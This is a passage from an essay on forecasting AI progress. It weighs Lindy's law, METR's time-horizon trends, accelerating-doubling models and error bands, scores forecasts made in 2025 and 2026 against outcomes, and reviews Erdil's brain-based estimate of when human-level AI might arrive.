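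Alexander argues that anyone who predicts that a trend will stop needs a model of when. For an epidemic, the model can be based on the infection rate and the number of people still susceptible. For the airspeed record, an engineer could have worked out the limit of each type of engine, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for the next type. A forecaster without such a model should use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

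The rule follows from assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life. For a trend that has already lasted t years,

chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

By this formula, a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The trend therefore has an even chance of lasting another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%.

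The Lindy's law estimate depends heavily on which trend is meant. Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape, and METR's trend got steeper around 2024. Counted from then, the faster trend was about two and a half years old in May 2026, which gives a 44% chance of it ending within two years. Lindy's law also doesn't indicate whether the trend will speed up or stall, since either would count as its end.

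#### A test on clock speed

Processor clock speeds are a good test case because they rose for decades and then almost stopped. In 2001, thirty years after Intel's first microprocessor, Lindy's law would have given growth an even chance of lasting until 2031 and a 12% chance of ending within four years, and clock speeds did level off within about four years.

Engineers who understood leakage current and heat did better. Dennard and his co-authors had expected leakage to remain manageable until 2004, so they had a model that gave a date, which is what Alexander asks for.

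The history of component counts favours Lindy's law instead. In 1985, when that trend was 26 years old, Lindy's law would have given it an even chance of lasting until 2011. Many engineers had expected optical lithography to fail by the mid-1980s, and they also had a mechanism to explain why, but manufacturers found ways around it. Alexander's advice to prefer a known mechanism over Lindy's law is therefore sound only when there is no way around the limit.

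For AI, the cost of computing power is the closest thing to a cause of slowdown that can be given a date. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that it will slow growth from about 2028. Their forecast meets Alexander's standard because it includes a cause, a time and a size. But it predicts a longer doubling time rather than a ceiling, and it assumes that AI does not take over much of the research.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

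In the third reading, doubling times themselves keep shrinking. A simple version, used in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, has each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total time for all of them is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

An infinite number of doublings therefore takes only ten times as long as the first one. METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. If the first doubling takes that long, the curve becomes infinite after 43 months, which is June 2029 if we count from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

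| Months from start | Growth if every doubling takes 4.3 months | Growth if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9-fold | 8.6-fold |
| 24 | 48-fold | 216-fold |
| 36 | 330-fold | about 150,000-fold |
| 42 | 870-fold | about 56 billion-fold |
| 43 | 1,020-fold | infinite |

The formula gives infinite horizons in June 2029, but it must fail before then. The time left until that date is always ten times the current doubling time, so with one month to go, horizons would have to double every three days. No developer could train and release models that quickly.

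An AI with finite abilities could, however, have an infinite time horizon. If longer tasks stopped being harder for it, no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason to expect something like this in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a reprint of *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely divide years-long projects into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks and keep good records might make progress on projects of almost any size.

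Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself be a two-month task. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that a "huge" weakness of their earlier method is the strong disagreement over whether horizons will accelerate. They were also unsure whether any finite horizon would mark the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

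The date when the curve reaches infinity is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes 5% less, the doublings take 86 months in total and the date moves to early 2033. If each takes 15% less, they take 29 months and the date is spring 2028.

#### Evidence for acceleration

Early data can't determine the size of the reduction, for much the same reason that they can't determine a sigmoid's ceiling. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. From that starting point, steady doubling predicts a horizon of about 27 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released ten months later, and the accelerating series predicts 30 hours. The reported horizon was about 40 hours.

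Measured doubling times have shortened since METR's first estimate. This could be a one-time speed-up caused by reasoning models, or part of a continuing acceleration. Some of it may also be an illusion, since Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, so models would cross that range unusually fast.

METR's own estimates suggest instead that growth sped up after models left the easy range. On its January 2026 suite, the best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Opus 4.5. Each of these figures is uncertain by a factor of nearly two or more, so this is only moderate evidence.

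The usual explanation for a continuing acceleration is that AI speeds up AI research. A 2025 essay, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, raised the good objection that AI was already helping programmers while METR collected its data, so the trend should already include that help. But a constant amount of help only keeps the line straight, so the help has to keep growing to bend it upwards. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the help grew a great deal during 2026, though people dispute how much of the speed-up would remain if computing power were scarce.

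### An illustration of the likely error

Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a rough idea of how wide a forecast of time horizons should be. They built it for the costs of ordinary technologies, so applying it to AI is an illustration and not a tested result. The inputs are:

- a drift of 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, from METR's 196-day doubling time (which it rounds to seven months)
- six years of data, so m = 6
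- a volatility K of about 1.0, from their line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

The volatility is the weakest input because it extends a line fitted to slower technologies. Over three years, the central forecast is e^(3 × 1.29), or 48-fold growth. The standard error is

1.0 × √(3 + 9/6) = 2.1

in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 8. Roughly two thirds of outcomes should therefore lie between 6-fold and 400-fold growth. If shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other as much as Farmer and Lafond estimated, the factor is about 14.

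This range is so wide that it barely distinguishes between exponential growth, levelling off and acceleration. If horizons stopped growing for three years, they would end up 1.8 standard deviations below the central forecast, which is unlikely but possible. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 196 days, horizons would grow about 220-fold over the same period, which is well within one standard deviation of the central forecast.

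METR's March 2025 forecast provides one check. Its trend implied a time horizon of about six hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the reported horizon was nearly seven times that. The formula gives a standard error of a factor of 3.9 for a forecast 18 months ahead, so the miss was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. One result can't confirm the volatility, but it suggests that 1.0 is not absurdly high.

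The three-year error amounts to about 20 months. That may be accurate enough for planning a research programme, but not for deciding whether a safeguard has to be ready next year.

### How forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

Some of the boldest forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. He judged progress that year to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

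tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's horizon at 80% success, which was 25 minutes. A reader replied that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of the year and that no 2025 model was likely to get there. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's authors, found that its measurable predictions had come true at about 65% of the expected pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in.

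In 2026 the errors were mostly underestimates instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who predicted the slowest progress, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

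| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
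| Most forecasters: a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd blames his early misses partly on not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or fall back. He often forecast a point halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. If most forecasters made the same wrong guess about this change in the trend, their errors on mathematics, programming and time horizons are close to a single error, and the long list of misses is less impressive than it looks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

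Several people publicly admitted they had been too conservative. The sceptical essay on METR's paper now carries a note from 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. With less than a month left in the year, the latest reported figure is about 40 hours, well above her first median but well below her revised guess, so she may have overcorrected.

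The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecast dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

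They were right to revise their forecast after such a surprise, but the new one relies heavily on a single report whose most informative evidence Anthropic withheld. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their revisions, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within six to 12 months. It also notes that many sceptics remain.

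Whether the forecasts were too slow also depends on the measure. Naam compared the horizons in *AI 2027* with those on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks at 80% success, and found the scenario's more than 100 times too high. This doesn't quite show that the prediction failed, because *AI 2027* extrapolated horizons on METR's tasks, which are much tidier. But it would have badly misled readers who took it as a description of office work, even while its authors were finding progress faster than they expected.

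### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

All these forecasts extend trends in tasks that AI can already partly do. A test on which every model scores near zero has no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can partly do but badly for those at which current AI fails completely.

He gives examples of economists who assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought automation depended on programmers writing explicit rules for each situation. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write and draw. A 2016 table of AI's important abilities, by the researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming and mathematics.

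Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible and sets an upper limit on the resources needed for it. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Over the billion seconds of a person's first 30 years, that comes to 10^24 calculations of training, which the largest AI models had already exceeded. AI developers also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

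Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence, and Erdil puts a physical limit of 10^45 on the number of useful calculations this could have taken. Developers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining powers of ten. If the total compute developers have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, which gives them a roughly 16% to 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. He halves this to allow for model errors, leaving about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

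The number is rough because it depends on a very loose upper limit and an arbitrary choice of probabilities. It also relies on extrapolation, since the thousandfold increase is a trend forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999, when he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict human-level AI for 2029.

Erdil's reasoning has done better at predicting which tasks AI would master first. He expected AI to do well at tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people a highly efficient method. Scientific reasoning fits that description much better than vision or movement, so he expected it to be exposed to automation, although an influential study had treated it as protected. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected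 to take about three decades.
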